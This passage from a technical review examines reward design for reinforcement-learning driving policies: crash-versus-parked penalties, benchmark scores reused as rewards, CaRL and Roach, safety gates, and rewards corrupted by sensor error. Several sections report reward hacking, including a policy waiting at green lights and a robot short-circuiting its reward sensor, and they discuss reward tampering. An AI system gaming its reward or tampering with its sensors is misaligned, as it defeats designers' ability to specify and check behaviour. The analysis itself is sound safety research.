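The comparison is rough because the figures for human drivers include only crashes reported to the police and cover long stretches of easy road, while the two simulated tasks have a junction or a crowd every 20 to 40 m. The racing game was also not designed to meet road standards. But these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

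### Would a heavy penalty stop the car from moving?

The usual defence of small crash penalties is that large ones teach an unskilled policy to stay parked. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that PPO converged to a speed near zero when the reward was −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. This is weak support for the defence, because a parked car already gets the highest possible return when there is no reward for progress, and a smaller penalty would not change that. Another reward in the same comparison is more relevant, because its large safety penalties produced driving that was comfortable but often too cautious.

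Knox and colleagues agree that the problem is real but reject small penalties as the solution, because the true reward should not depend on how well the policy drives. They suggest keeping the true penalty fixed and either starting from a policy that already drives fairly well or temporarily using a lower collision weight as an explicit form of shaping.

Post-training now begins with such a policy, but that may not be enough. If the reward gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 829,000 for a crash, a policy that crashes once every 100,000 km still scores higher by staying parked. Knox and colleagues did not test their suggestions, and they leave it to future work to show that a policy can learn from such a reward.

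### Missing terms, double counting and tuning

All ten reward functions that Knox and colleagues studied in detail left out at least one outcome they consider important, such as fuel use, obeying the law or the passengers' experience. If the reward doesn't cover how passengers feel, the car may brake late enough to frighten them, even when it stops safely.

A reward term can also measure the wrong thing. Suppose one car always stops halfway to the destination, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. A reward for the share of the route completed gives both an average of 0.5. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the car that sometimes cancels, because the other always leaves them stranded.

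A reward can also give something too much weight by counting it twice. If there is one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, damage to the car is penalized twice. This overweights the damage compared with injuries and makes it harder for the designer to predict what the combined reward will encourage. One solution is to split the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to objects and repairs, and count the repairs only once.

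Most designers choose the weights by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had trained a policy, watched it drive, changed the reward and repeated this until they were satisfied. This catches obvious loopholes, which may be why the survey found no spectacular ones. But the final reward suits the algorithm and training length that the team used while tuning it. If the team then trains for longer, the policy may find new loopholes. A comparison of algorithms using this reward also favours the one used for tuning.

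Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for a shaping term that the designer has defined separately, or when watching the policy changes the designer's mind about what a good drive is. For the true reward, they suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the weights no longer depend on how one policy happened to drive. Some of the prices already exist; in 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million.

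### Audits of newer rewards

The surveyed papers are now six to nine years old, but later reviews found many of the same faults. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the reward functions they reviewed just added up their terms, and that none adjusted to the driving context. Nine papers left out comfort. The reviewers consider the eight checks hard to apply by hand, because nobody can list every situation in which a reward might encourage bad driving. They call for automatic validation.

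*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a way to check a reward automatically for some design flaws. The designer writes the reward as a set of states with rules for moving between them. In the paper's example, when the car gets too close to an obstacle, the safety reward starts to fall and the rewards for comfort and progress stop growing. A program then searches for any case in which the other rewards could make up for the unsafe behaviour, so that the designer can correct the reward before training begins. The check covers only the situations in the designer's model of the car and its surroundings.

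Yang and colleagues write that post-training now often uses benchmark scores, including NAVSIM's PDM score, as rewards. Designers then don't have to tune a reward for each project, but any fault in the benchmark carries over to the reward.

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested the PDM score, which gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. They shifted route-following paths sideways so that the car drove the wrong way for an average of 8.8 m. They kept 42 pairs of original and shifted paths in which neither path caused a collision or left the road and the other terms of the score were nearly equal. The shift changed the average score by only 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

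They also compared released models before and after optimisation. The table gives percentages for five pairs, in which the earlier model had learned by imitation and the later one by reinforcement learning:

| Model | PDM score | Correct direction | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 80.2 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | 86.9 → 90.3 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 85.7 → 83.2 |
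| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 |
| DiffusionDrive, version 1 to 2 | 88.1 → 90.9 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 86.0 → 84.0 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 81.3 → 82.7 |

Four of the five models scored higher but kept to their lanes less well. The fifth, NoRD, improved on everything, perhaps because it started from a much lower level. Leaving a term out of the score therefore allows driving to get worse but does not guarantee it. The losses were also modest. An extended score that counts direction and lane keeping still rose for all five models, although DiffusionDrive's rise was too small to be statistically convincing.

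Comfort is part of the PDM score, but only as a pass or a fail, and just 0.14% of the plans failed, so planning a smoother path almost never raises the score. The benchmark also scores the simulated drive, which is smoother than the planned path. In the smaller ReCogDrive model, reinforcement learning raised the average peak acceleration in the plans from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the peak in the simulated drive rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². A real car that followed the plans more closely would give a rougher ride than the one the benchmark scored.

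### A score with gaps between its checks

Waymo's rater feedback score has a different loophole, because it checks a path only at 3 and 5 seconds. At 15 metres per second, the car covers 45 metres before the first check. A path could swing a metre over the centre line and back in that distance without losing points.

Besides checking the path every second during training, Lu and colleagues addressed a second loophole. The score compares a path with up to three that people have rated and counts only the highest result, so a policy can learn to match whichever rated path is easiest to copy. They replaced this maximum with a weighted average in which each rated path has the weight

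w_p = exp(τy_p) / Σ exp(τy_q).

Here y_p is people's rating of path p, the sum covers all the rated paths, and τ controls how strongly the average favours the highest-rated path. The policy cannot influence the weights, because they depend only on the ratings.

Suppose people rated two very different paths 9 and 7. Under the maximum, a policy that copies the path rated 7 earns 7 points, only 2 fewer than it would earn for copying the better one. With τ = 0.3, the weights are about 0.65 and 0.35, so copying the worse path earns 2.5 points and copying the better one earns 5.8. This pushes the policy much more strongly toward the better path, even if that path is harder to copy.

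With the original reward, the trained model's best score on scenes kept out of training was 7.99. Adding only the extra checks gave 7.97, while adding only the weighted average gave 8.15. Adding both gave 8.21 with τ = 0.3, but 8.13 with the τ used for the weighted average alone. The improvement therefore seems to come from the weighted average. The improvement is also uncertain, because Lu and colleagues chose the best version and reported its score using the same 100 driving sequences.

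The test used Waymo's original score, which still checks the path only at 3 and 5 seconds, so these results give little evidence about whether the extra checks stopped the path from drifting at other times. A direct test would measure the positions at 1, 2 and 4 seconds with and without the extra checks.

### How the reward changes what a policy attends to

Two policies can score almost equally well and still respond to different parts of a scene. Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, compared three policies with the same network design and training data but different rewards. The basic reward takes away 1 point each for a collision, leaving the road and running a red light. The second reward adds 0.2 for progress and takes away 0.2 for leaving the route. The complete reward adds terms for comfort and speeding, plus a penalty for getting close to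 a collision:

−0.2 × max(0, 1 − TTC/1.5)

TTC is the time to collision in seconds, so the penalty starts at 1.5 seconds and grows to 0.2 at the moment of impact.

The policies' network takes 280 inputs that describe the car, other road users, the road, traffic lights and the route. It assigns them attention weights, which add up to 100% and control how much each input contributes to the next stage of the network.

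| Reward | Benchmark accuracy | Attention to the route | Attention to other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.7% | 7.1% | – |
| With progress and route | 97.3% | 33.5% | 4.2% |
| Complete | 97.4% | 16.4% | 5.6% |

The policy with no reward for following the route largely ignored the route. The complete reward moved some attention from the route to other road users, even when no collision was near. In 16 of the 26 scenarios with enough calm driving to compare, the policy with the complete reward attended more to other road users during the calm periods than the policy without the proximity penalty did. In the other ten, the difference disappeared or reversed.

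Benabdelouahad and colleagues suggest using attention to check whether a reward has had its intended effect, but their own results are a reason for caution. In the 50 scenarios they analysed, the policy with the complete reward crashed or left the road in eight, while the policy that paid less attention to other road users did so in none. Attention weights also do not necessarily explain a network's decisions. The figure for the basic reward comes from only three scenarios. The complete reward added comfort and speed terms as well as the proximity penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect.

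### Repairing a reward with people's preferences

A designer who finds a fault in a reward usually edits it by hand and trains again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this with a method called preference-based reward repair. It keeps the designer's reward and adds a learned correction g:

new reward = designer's reward + g

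The program first trains a policy on the current reward. It then shows people pairs of attempts at the task, one by this policy and one by a reference policy, and asks them to choose the better attempt in each pair. The reference policy can be as simple as a rough imitation of human driving. A neural network learns g from people's choices, and the cycle repeats with the corrected reward.

To fit g, the program assumes that people prefer attempt 1 to attempt 2 with probability

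P = 1 / (1 + exp(G₂ − G₁)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns under the corrected reward. Many corrections could fit the same choices, so training also favours small ones. If the designer's reward already ranks a pair correctly, training keeps g close to zero for both attempts. If the ranking is wrong, it keeps g close to zero for the attempt that people preferred, which pushes the correction onto the other one.

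The CARLA team's 2017 reward gives 501 points for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked, although people would prefer the parked car. The program could correct the ranking by giving the parked car more than 501 points, but that would teach the policy to stay parked. The method instead favours subtracting more than 501 points from the drive that crashed.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, only one of which involved vehicles. In that task, the policy controls a group of self-driving vehicles on a motorway where other traffic is trying to merge. The designer's reward is the average speed, and the policy learns to block the slip road so nobody can join and slow the traffic down. Training with the repaired reward produced better traffic flow than the reference policy did, but the method did not outperform an existing one that learns the whole reward from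 preferences by a statistically significant margin. The other tasks covered pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and watering tomatoes in a grid world. In each, the method significantly outperformed every alternative at some stage of training.

The evidence for driving is therefore one test of traffic control, which did not require a car to steer through a street or avoid a pedestrian. A program also generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random errors. Real people might disagree with one another or miss a dangerous moment in a long drive.

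Comparing drives is a promising way to find faults that appear often, such as a blocked slip road, but it is much less suited to setting the penalty for a rare crash. If a policy crashes once in 50,000 trips, people could compare thousands of its drives without seeing a crash, and their choices would give no evidence of how large the penalty should be.

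## Training with simpler rewards at larger scale

Reward shaping is most useful when driving experience is scarce, because an untrained policy may never complete a trip by chance. If a simulator supplies hundreds of millions of time steps, a designer may be able to leave out most of the shaping terms and avoid their side effects. Jaeger and colleagues tested this in CARLA by comparing CaRL's simple reward with the shaped reward of an earlier policy called Roach.

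### The Roach reward and the green-light loophole

Zhang and colleagues trained Roach in 2021 with a reward that increases as the car gets closer to a desired speed, position and heading, which hand-written rules calculate at every time step. Toromanoff and colleagues introduced this design in *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019). The design includes the lane-centring penalty that discourages a car from giving a cyclist more room.

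The speed term is

r_speed = 1 − |s − s_desired| / s_max,

where s is the car's speed. Roach's maximum speed is 6 metres per second, so on a clear road a car at 3 metres per second earns 0.5 and a stationary car earns nothing. At a red light the desired speed is zero, and a stationary car earns the full 1.

A policy trained this way can only be as good as the rules. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Roach slows down on motorways for vehicles in neighbouring lanes, because the rules count them as obstacles, and suggested building "a less artificial reward". The rules also fix where the car must change lanes, and the training episode ends if it strays more than 3.5 m from the planned lane. If another vehicle blocks the lane change, the car has to stop on the motorway and wait. Jaeger and colleagues found that Roach often fails to stop and collides with the vehicle.

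They also found that Roach sometimes learned to exploit a loophole by waiting at a green light until it turned red again. Traffic lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green for a short time. Suppose a light is green for 5 seconds and red for 20. With ten steps a second, γ = 0.99 and only the speed term counted, a car that stays put when the light turns green has a discounted return of about 57. Driving on returns 100 if the policy drives perfectly but only about 57 if it crashes every 13 seconds on average, so a policy that crashes more often than that does better by waiting.

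In many training runs, the policy eventually stopped waiting at green lights, but the habit did not always disappear completely. In one example, a fully trained policy slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that slowing down raised its chance of encountering a red light.

### CaRL's formula

CaRL's reward at each time step is

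r_t = RC_t × Π p_t − T.

RC_t is the percentage of the route the car completes in step t, and Π p_t is the product of several soft penalty factors between 0 and 1. The episode ends if the car hits something, leaves the road, runs a red light or a stop sign, strays more than 30 m from its route, or stays blocked for 90 seconds. The terminal penalty T is 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 otherwise.

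| Soft penalty | Factor in CARLA |
|---|---|
| On the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Away from the lane centre | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 to 0 over the first 8 km/h above the limit |
| Collision predicted within one second | 0.5, for the next 500 steps |
| k of six comfort limits exceeded | 1 − k/12, for the next 500 steps |

The training routes are 1 km long, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second earns 0.1 points per step. If it exceeds the speed limit by 4 km/h, it earns 0.05, and if it is also halfway between the lane centre and the marking, it earns 0.025. The comfort factor never reaches zero, because an untrained policy can't drive smoothly and would otherwise earn nothing.

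The design follows three principles. First, the total reward is finite, so a car can't collect more than 100 points by waiting at lights or driving in circles. Second, the reward specifies only what the car should achieve, and the policy learns how to do it without copying a rule-based planner. Third, the policy that earns the most reward should also score best on the benchmark.

The lane-centre factor is an exception to the second principle, because it is a hint about how to drive. Jaeger and colleagues included it because the policy otherwise ignored lanes and used the whole road surface. If the car moves 1 m off the centre of a 3.5 m lane for three seconds to give a cyclist more room, it loses about 1.7 points. If it has a collision with half the route left, it loses 51 points. Without discounting, moving over therefore increases the expected total reward only if it cuts the chance of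 a collision by more than 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.2 in the earlier example with Toromanoff and colleagues' reward.

CaRL also rewards the car at every step in which it makes progress, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy could learn from a single reward for reaching the destination.

### Results with more data

The comparison depends on the mini-batch size, which is the number of time steps that PPO averages over for one adjustment of the network. Larger mini-batches make each adjustment less noisy and allow more simulators to run in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues trained five policies for each combination of reward and mini-batch size and tested each policy three times. The table gives the average driving score and the standard deviation between training runs:

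| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With Roach's reward and the larger mini-batch, the policy learned to stand still on many routes. A car standing in its lane scores well on position and orientation, and it risks losing those rewards when it starts to move. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that noisy updates help a policy escape a local optimum like this one, and that large mini-batches average out the noise.

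Another possible explanation is that training ended too early for the policy to recover. The larger mini-batch came from collecting four times as much data per round, so the network received only a quarter as many updates over the 10 million time steps of training. By the end, the policy had started to accelerate but hadn't yet learned to steer.

The best score was 34 with Roach's reward and 38 with CaRL's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The large improvement came from training at larger scale. A later version of CaRL, whose input covered a larger area around the car, scored 31 ± 7 after 10 million time steps and 64 ± 2, averaged over three training runs, after 300 million. The longer training used mini-batches of 16,384, so 30 times as much data produced only about twice as many updates. If Roach's reward really fails with large mini-batches, it could not have been scaled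 up in this way, but the comparison does not include a 300-million-step run with that reward.

CaRL scored 64, compared with 22 for Roach in its original set-up, 62 for PlanT, a planner trained by imitation, and 73 for PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner. PDM-Lite has an unusual advantage because it is given the type of each upcoming hazard and has special rules for some of them. CaRL drove 31% faster than PDM-Lite on average, but completed only 82% of the route and collided with vehicles at twice the rate. One of its two most common failures was missing motorway exits. Jaeger and colleagues gave the policy its planned route only inside junctions, so that it would choose its own lane elsewhere.

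### Crashing versus staying parked

CaRL measures route completion in percent, so a full route earns 100 points, and a collision subtracts 1. A car that drives well and crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns 0. On a 1 km route, a car needs to drive only 10 m before crashing to score as much as a parked one. CaRL's reward therefore fails the crash-versus-parked test, as did seven of the nine older rewards.

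The penalty is deliberately small so that an untrained policy still gains by driving. If it crashes after 50 m on average, it earns 5 − 1 = 4 points. If the penalty T were 10, it would earn −5 and learn to stay parked.

Ending the episode is a much larger deterrent than T, because the car loses all the reward it could have collected on the rest of the route. Without discounting, the policy has good reason to avoid a crash but little reason to hurry. But CaRL trained with γ = 0.99, which substantially reduces the value of delayed rewards.

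Suppose a car waiting to join a main road can pull out now, with probability p of a crash, or wait five seconds for a safe gap. If it then drives at 10 metres per second and has a long way to go, the rest of the route has a discounted value of about 10 points. Waiting reduces this to 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 6.05. Pulling out now is worth

10(1 − p) − p,

which is more than 6.05 whenever p is below 36%. Without any terminal penalty, the limit would be about 40%, so T makes little difference. To make the car wait when the risk is one in a million, T would have to be about 4 million, and an untrained policy would never set off.

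The trained policy may well drive more carefully than this, since its rate of collisions with vehicles was about a seventh of Roach's. But the reward doesn't favor reducing crash risk to anything like a human driver's if doing so takes time. Matching the reward to the benchmark doesn't fix this, because CARLA's driving score also ranks crashing halfway through a route above staying parked.

The nuPlan version of CaRL gives the opposite ranking. Its simulations always last 15 seconds, and policies drove aggressively because no reward was at stake after they finished the route. Jaeger and colleagues therefore multiplied the original reward by 0.4 and added a survival bonus of 0.4 points for each of the 150 steps. A car that stops safely and stays put now earns 60 points, and one that crashes halfway earns about 50. Very risky driving can still score well, however. A perfect drive earns 100,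 so a policy that crashed halfway through almost four out of five scenes and drove the rest perfectly would still match the stationary car.

### Where additional terms still help

At the smaller mini-batch size, CaRL's reward scored 13 points lower than Roach's and varied more between runs. A team limited to 10 million time steps and small mini-batches may therefore still do better with a shaped reward. This fits earlier findings, which Jaeger and colleagues cite, that simple rewards worked on empty roads but gave too little guidance in traffic.

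Extra reward terms can still help when there is more training data. Jaeger and colleagues trained another version for nuPlan that added separate rewards for time to collision, comfort and speed to route completion, using the benchmark's weights, and doubled the training data to a billion time steps. The score in reactive traffic rose from 90.6 to 93.1. In early experiments, the same kind of reward made driving worse in CARLA, where a car starts from rest and can collect the comfort and safety rewards by staying still. In nuPlan, the car starts at the human driver's speed, so it can't avoid driving at first.

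Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also kept terms for lane position and comfort in GIGAFLOW, which scored 93.8 on the same test. Jaeger and colleagues note that GIGAFLOW used about a trillion samples, 1,000 times as many as their version, and suggest that learning to drive under many different reward weights takes more data. However, GIGAFLOW's total includes a sample for every road user at every step, and these may be less useful than samples from separate drives.

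The nuPlan scores are a weak measure of how well either policy handles other drivers. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, found that following a lane and checking for collisions is enough for a high score on this test. They trained a policy by self-play with a reward based only on collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. Their own test gives zero for colliding, leaving the road or not reaching the goal, and otherwise scores lane-keeping and comfort.

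In 1,000 scenes chosen for difficult interactions, with rule-driven traffic, the policy scored 45 and the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 24. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, the policy scored 58 and the planner 64. A combination that used the learned policy only when none of the planner's paths was acceptable scored 57 on the difficult scenes and 69 on the random ones. Hand-written rules can therefore supply some of what a simple reward leaves out.

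Many researchers still add up shaping terms. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines progress, speed and lane-centring terms with rewards and penalties at the end of a drive. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) uses more than ten terms in CARLA. One subtracts a point per step for each metre per second the car is above or below 5 metres per second, while a collision subtracts 500 points. A car that stops for 100 steps therefore loses at least as many points as it would in a collision, even if it stopped for a pedestrian.

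### Safety gates in post-training

Several post-training systems multiply reward terms so that progress can't make up for a crash. *World Engine* (2026) describes a system that finds dangerous moments in recorded driving, rebuilds them in a photorealistic simulator and uses variations of them to further train a model that first learned by imitation. Its reward uses the PDM score's formula, which multiplies a weighted average of progress (5/12), time to collision (5/12) and comfort (2/12) by separate terms for collisions and leaving the road. Either of those two terms can reduce the whole reward to zero, though a single collision with a static object only halves it.

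A plan to stay parked in a safe place scores 7/12, or 0.58, because it gets full marks for everything except progress. A plan that hits another vehicle scores 0, however far it gets. Because of the gate, staying parked therefore scores higher than crashing, so this reward passes the crash-versus-parked test, which CaRL's reward in CARLA fails.

The gate does much less to limit risk. It stops progress from making up for a crash in the same drive, but successful drives can still make up for crashes in others. If a bold plan earns 1 when it works and 0 when it ends in a crash, it earns more on average than staying parked as long as the chance of a crash is below 5/12 (42%). The gate can take away only what the plan would otherwise have earned, so a crash never lowers the reward by more than 1 point.

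World Engine also penalises the model for straying from its imitation-trained starting point, which may discourage such gambles. Its developers report that weighting progress and time to collision equally helped keep the model from stopping indefinitely or accelerating through near misses, but they don't give results for other weights.

The model was tested on 288 dangerous four-second scenes. Before post-training, it completed 73.7% of them without colliding or leaving the road. Post-training raised this success rate to 88.9%, with almost no change in progress. Training on fixed replays of synthetic scenes gave a success rate of 87.2%, but progress fell by about 30%. Training on ordinary recordings reduced the success rate to 69.6%. The choice of training scenes therefore made a large difference even with this kind of reward.

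The team also applied the method to Huawei's driving system, where it reduced collisions in simulated cut-ins by 45.5%. On about 200 km of roads in Shanghai, the post-trained model needed no interventions and the original needed one, but that distance is far too short to estimate a crash rate. The team acknowledges that its hand-written reward terms may miss some of what people want from a drive. Yang and colleagues describe learned reward models as an alternative for qualities that are hard to write as rules.

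Other experiments have added terms to rewards like this one, with mixed results. *CARE-Drive* (2026) added a progress reward that depends on safety and compared five more epochs of training with and without it, from the same starting point. The PDM score rose only from 88.7 to 88.8, and doubling the new term's weight lowered it to slightly below the original.

In *CAR-VLA* (2026), by contrast, the basic reward improved progress but lowered other parts of the score, leaving the model 1.3 points below its imitation-trained version on NAVSIM's extended score. Adding a term for the geometry of the path raised the score by 2.5 points, to 89.7. With this term, progress fell, but collision avoidance and road-keeping recovered. A term for the model's reasoning then raised the score to 90.3.

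A gate's strictness also affects performance. Sheng and colleagues tried several safety thresholds on their bonus for unfamiliar paths and got the best PDM score with 0.9. Lower thresholds were less effective at separating unusual but safe paths from dangerous ones.

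## Rewards computed from the vehicle's own sensors

A safety gate can remove the reward after a collision only if the program detects the collision. A simulator records every contact exactly, but a policy that learns on the road or from road recordings trains on a reward estimated from sensor data, and that estimate may be wrong.

### From event to reward

Suppose the designer takes away 1 point whenever the car passes a cyclist with less than 1 m to spare, and the car passes one at 0.8 m. The car's cameras, lidar and radar record the scene, and perception software turns their data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The reward formula compares the estimated gap with 1 m. The training program stores the result with the state and the action, and the next update uses it. An error at any point on the way can change the reward:

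| Error | Example | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The measured gap varies by 20 cm between readings | Some close passes go unpenalised and some safe ones don't |
| Bias | A misaligned lidar adds 30 cm to every gap on the right | The pass at 0.8 m counts as 1.1 m every time |
| Delay | The software takes 0.3 seconds to confirm an object | The penalty comes three time steps late |
| Dropout | Low sun blinds the camera for two seconds | Twenty time steps have no measurement |
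| Missed object | The software mistakes the cyclist for part of a hedge | There is no penalty, however small the gap |

A short delay usually does little harm. With γ = 0.99, a three-step delay reduces the discounted penalty by about 3%, although the update may also discourage the steering correction made just before the late penalty arrived. When a sensor drops out, the designer has to choose a penalty for the steps with missing readings. If it is zero, the policy isn't penalized for driving without sensor data, but if it is large, the policy is penalized for dropouts caused by the weather.

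Noise that averages zero and doesn't depend on how the car drives leaves every policy's average return unchanged, but the program needs more data to find the best policy. This doesn't quite hold when the reward has a threshold, such as a penalty for passing closer than 1 m. If the readings vary around the true gap with a standard deviation of 20 cm, a pass at 1.2 m is penalized 16% of the time and a pass at 0.8 m goes unpenalized 16% of the time. The policy may then leave a little more room than the designer asked for, which is harmless.

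### Errors that depend on how the car drives

An error that varies with the car's behaviour can change which policy is best. Suppose a car can take either of two routes to the same destination, and trees along route B often hide its violations from the sensors:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per 100 km | 1 | 2 |
| Share detected | 95% | 40% |
| Recorded violations per 100 km | 0.95 | 0.80 |

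At 10 points per violation, the recorded penalty is 9.5 per 100 km on route A and 8 on route B. The policy therefore learns to take route B, where it commits twice as many violations. With more driving, the recorded data favor the wrong route more strongly. After about 31,000 km on each route, the gap between the recorded rates is about two standard errors.

If the car detected half of the violations on both routes, it would record 0.5 and 1 violations, and route A would still earn the higher reward. But the penalty would be half what the designer intended, so the policy would accept twice as many violations to save the same amount of time.

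Dividing each recorded rate by its detection rate gives the true rates of 1 and 2. But the car's own data don't contain the detection rates, because violations that the sensors miss aren't recorded.

This can happen even when the policy doesn't choose the route, because its speed, lane position and following distance all affect what the sensors detect. A car that follows close behind a truck has a poor view of the crossing ahead, so it may record fewer conflicts with pedestrians than a car that stays further back.

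### What one faulty signal cannot reveal

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe the problem with two reward functions:

R_obs(s) = C_s( R_true(s) )

R_true is the reward the designer wants to give in state s, and R_obs is the reward the training program receives. The corruption function C_s maps R_true to R_obs. It leaves the reward unchanged where the sensors work, but turns a bad reward into a good one in a state where they always miss violations.

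If the corruption can take any form, no algorithm can reliably learn the true reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proof pairs every possible world with a second one, where a state worth R_true in the first is worth 1 − R_true. The corruption in the second world hides this difference, so both worlds produce the same observed rewards. A policy behaves identically in both, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. Regret is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy, and every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half of the largest worst-case regret any policy can have. The two routes illustrate the problem on a small scale, since recorded rates of 0.95 and 0.80 are consistent with either route being safer.

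Knowing that corruption is rare may not be enough to prevent large losses. Everitt and colleagues construct problems in which at most two states are corrupt, the learner can reach every state, and high rewards are common. A learner that maximises the observed reward can still lose an average of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the loss is 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. A learner that treats the observed rewards only as evidence about the true reward can lose just as much, because it cannot find out which states are corrupt.

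The reason is that each state is "self-observing": the learner finds out the reward of a state only by being in it. If a faulty sensor makes a state look excellent, no observation from anywhere else contradicts it. The solution is feedback about a state from outside that state. Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the true reward if, for every state, at least one of these holds:

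- the learner can observe its reward from a state that is known to be reliable
- the learner can observe its reward from more than 2q states, of which at most q give false reports

In the second case, a majority vote is always right. If at most one report can be false, three are enough.

For a car, the other viewpoints could be a roadside camera, a second vehicle or a person who reviews the recording. Three sensors on the same roof may not count as three viewpoints, because a truck that hides a motorcycle from the camera probably hides it from the lidar and radar too. A majority vote among the sensors would then miss the motorcycle.

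### Exploiting a faulty reading or altering the sensor

A policy that learns to take route B exploits a faulty reading by driving where the sensor works badly, but it leaves the sensor itself unchanged. If a policy instead changes the sensor, the stored data or the reward program, researchers call this reward tampering. The boundary isn't always sharp. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward, so an ordinary action damages the sensor. Neither exploiting a faulty reading nor reward tampering requires a plan to cheat, because training reinforces any action that leads to a higher computed reward.

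*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes experiments outside driving in which standard algorithms learned to collect false rewards and did worse at the real task. In one, a simulated four-legged robot received a false bonus when it hit the ground hard while moving forward fast, which imitated an overloaded motion sensor. In another, set in a grid world, a switch changed the recorded reward for a rock from −1 to +10, although the true reward stayed the same. The researchers built these faults in, so the experiments show that a standard algorithm can find and exploit a fault, but not how often real sensors have one.

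A driving policy controls the steering and acceleration, so it can't edit the program that computes its reward, but it could affect a sensor indirectly, for example by following a truck through spray until dirt covers the camera. There seems to be no published case of a driving policy learning to do this. The Tartu policy that drove around the stop line exploited a badly written rule, and its simulator measured everything exactly. The lack of published cases is only mildly reassuring, because most of these policies trained in simulators with perfect measurements, where they had nothing to gain from interfering with a sensor.

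### Measurement error in shaping terms

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged when the potential is exact. It can do the same when a sensor measures the potential badly. Suppose the reading at step t is

m_t = Φ(s_t) + e_t,

where e_t is the error. The shaping term is F_t = γm_{t+1} − m_t, and its discounted sum over a drive of T steps is

γᵀm_T − m₀.

The readings between the first and the last cancel, errors included, as exact potentials do. If the program sets the final potential to zero, only −m₀ remains, and the policy can't influence it. The readings cancel even if their errors are large, biased and dependent on how the car drives.

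In potential-based shaping, the error in a sensor reading cancels only if the program stores the reading and uses the same number twice, first as the next state's potential and then as the current state's. Perception software often revises an estimate when a new camera frame arrives. If the error is e′_t in the first use and e_t in the second, the sum of the shaping rewards includes an extra γᵗ(e′_t − e_t) for that step. Without discounting, revisions that average 10 cm on one road add up to 100 m over 1,000 steps, which could make that road look better than it is.

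If the program uses the last measurement as the final potential instead of zero, γᵀm_T stays in the return, including its error. The policy can then gain by ending the drive where the measured potential is too high, for example in a tunnel where the positioning system places the car 200 m too close to its destination. If the car doesn't detect a light collision and drives on, the shaping terms still cancel when the drive ends, but the collision penalty is missing from the true reward and no shaping term can restore it.

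A brief sensor dropout is not a problem if the program substitutes some number for the missing reading and uses the same number in both rewards that depend on it. If the program deletes those rewards instead, the readings before and after the gap no longer cancel.

The cancellation keeps the best policy unchanged but doesn't make training easier. At 20 metres per second, a car gets 2 m closer to its destination in each 0.1-second step. If each distance reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 m, the error in the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 2.8 m. A single shaping reward is therefore only weak evidence of whether the car moved forwards. Updates based on short recordings retain much of this noise.

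Errors in ordinary shaping terms add up over time. Suppose the reward subtracts 0.25 points per step for each metre the car is from the lane centre, and worn markings make the camera place the car 20 cm too far to the right. At 10 steps per second, a car in the true centre loses 0.05 points per step, or 30 points a minute. A car 20 cm left of centre loses nothing, so the policy learns to drive there. If the same faulty measurement were used as the potential in potential-based shaping, the car would gain nothing overall by driving left of centre.

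### The safety driver's takeovers

A safety driver provides a partly independent check on the perception software, and may brake for a cyclist that the software misses. Wayve's 2018 experiment used this signal by ending each episode when the driver took over. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) instead subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward at the time step when the driver takes control. It does not penalize the following steps, because the policy is not controlling the car during them.

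The takeover has to come early enough. In *RoG-DAgger* (2026), a program in CARLA handed control to an expert when it predicted a collision that the expert could still avoid. The car then hit the other road user in 11.1% of cases, compared with 28.0% when the handover came 0.3 seconds later. An earlier handover brought no clear improvement.

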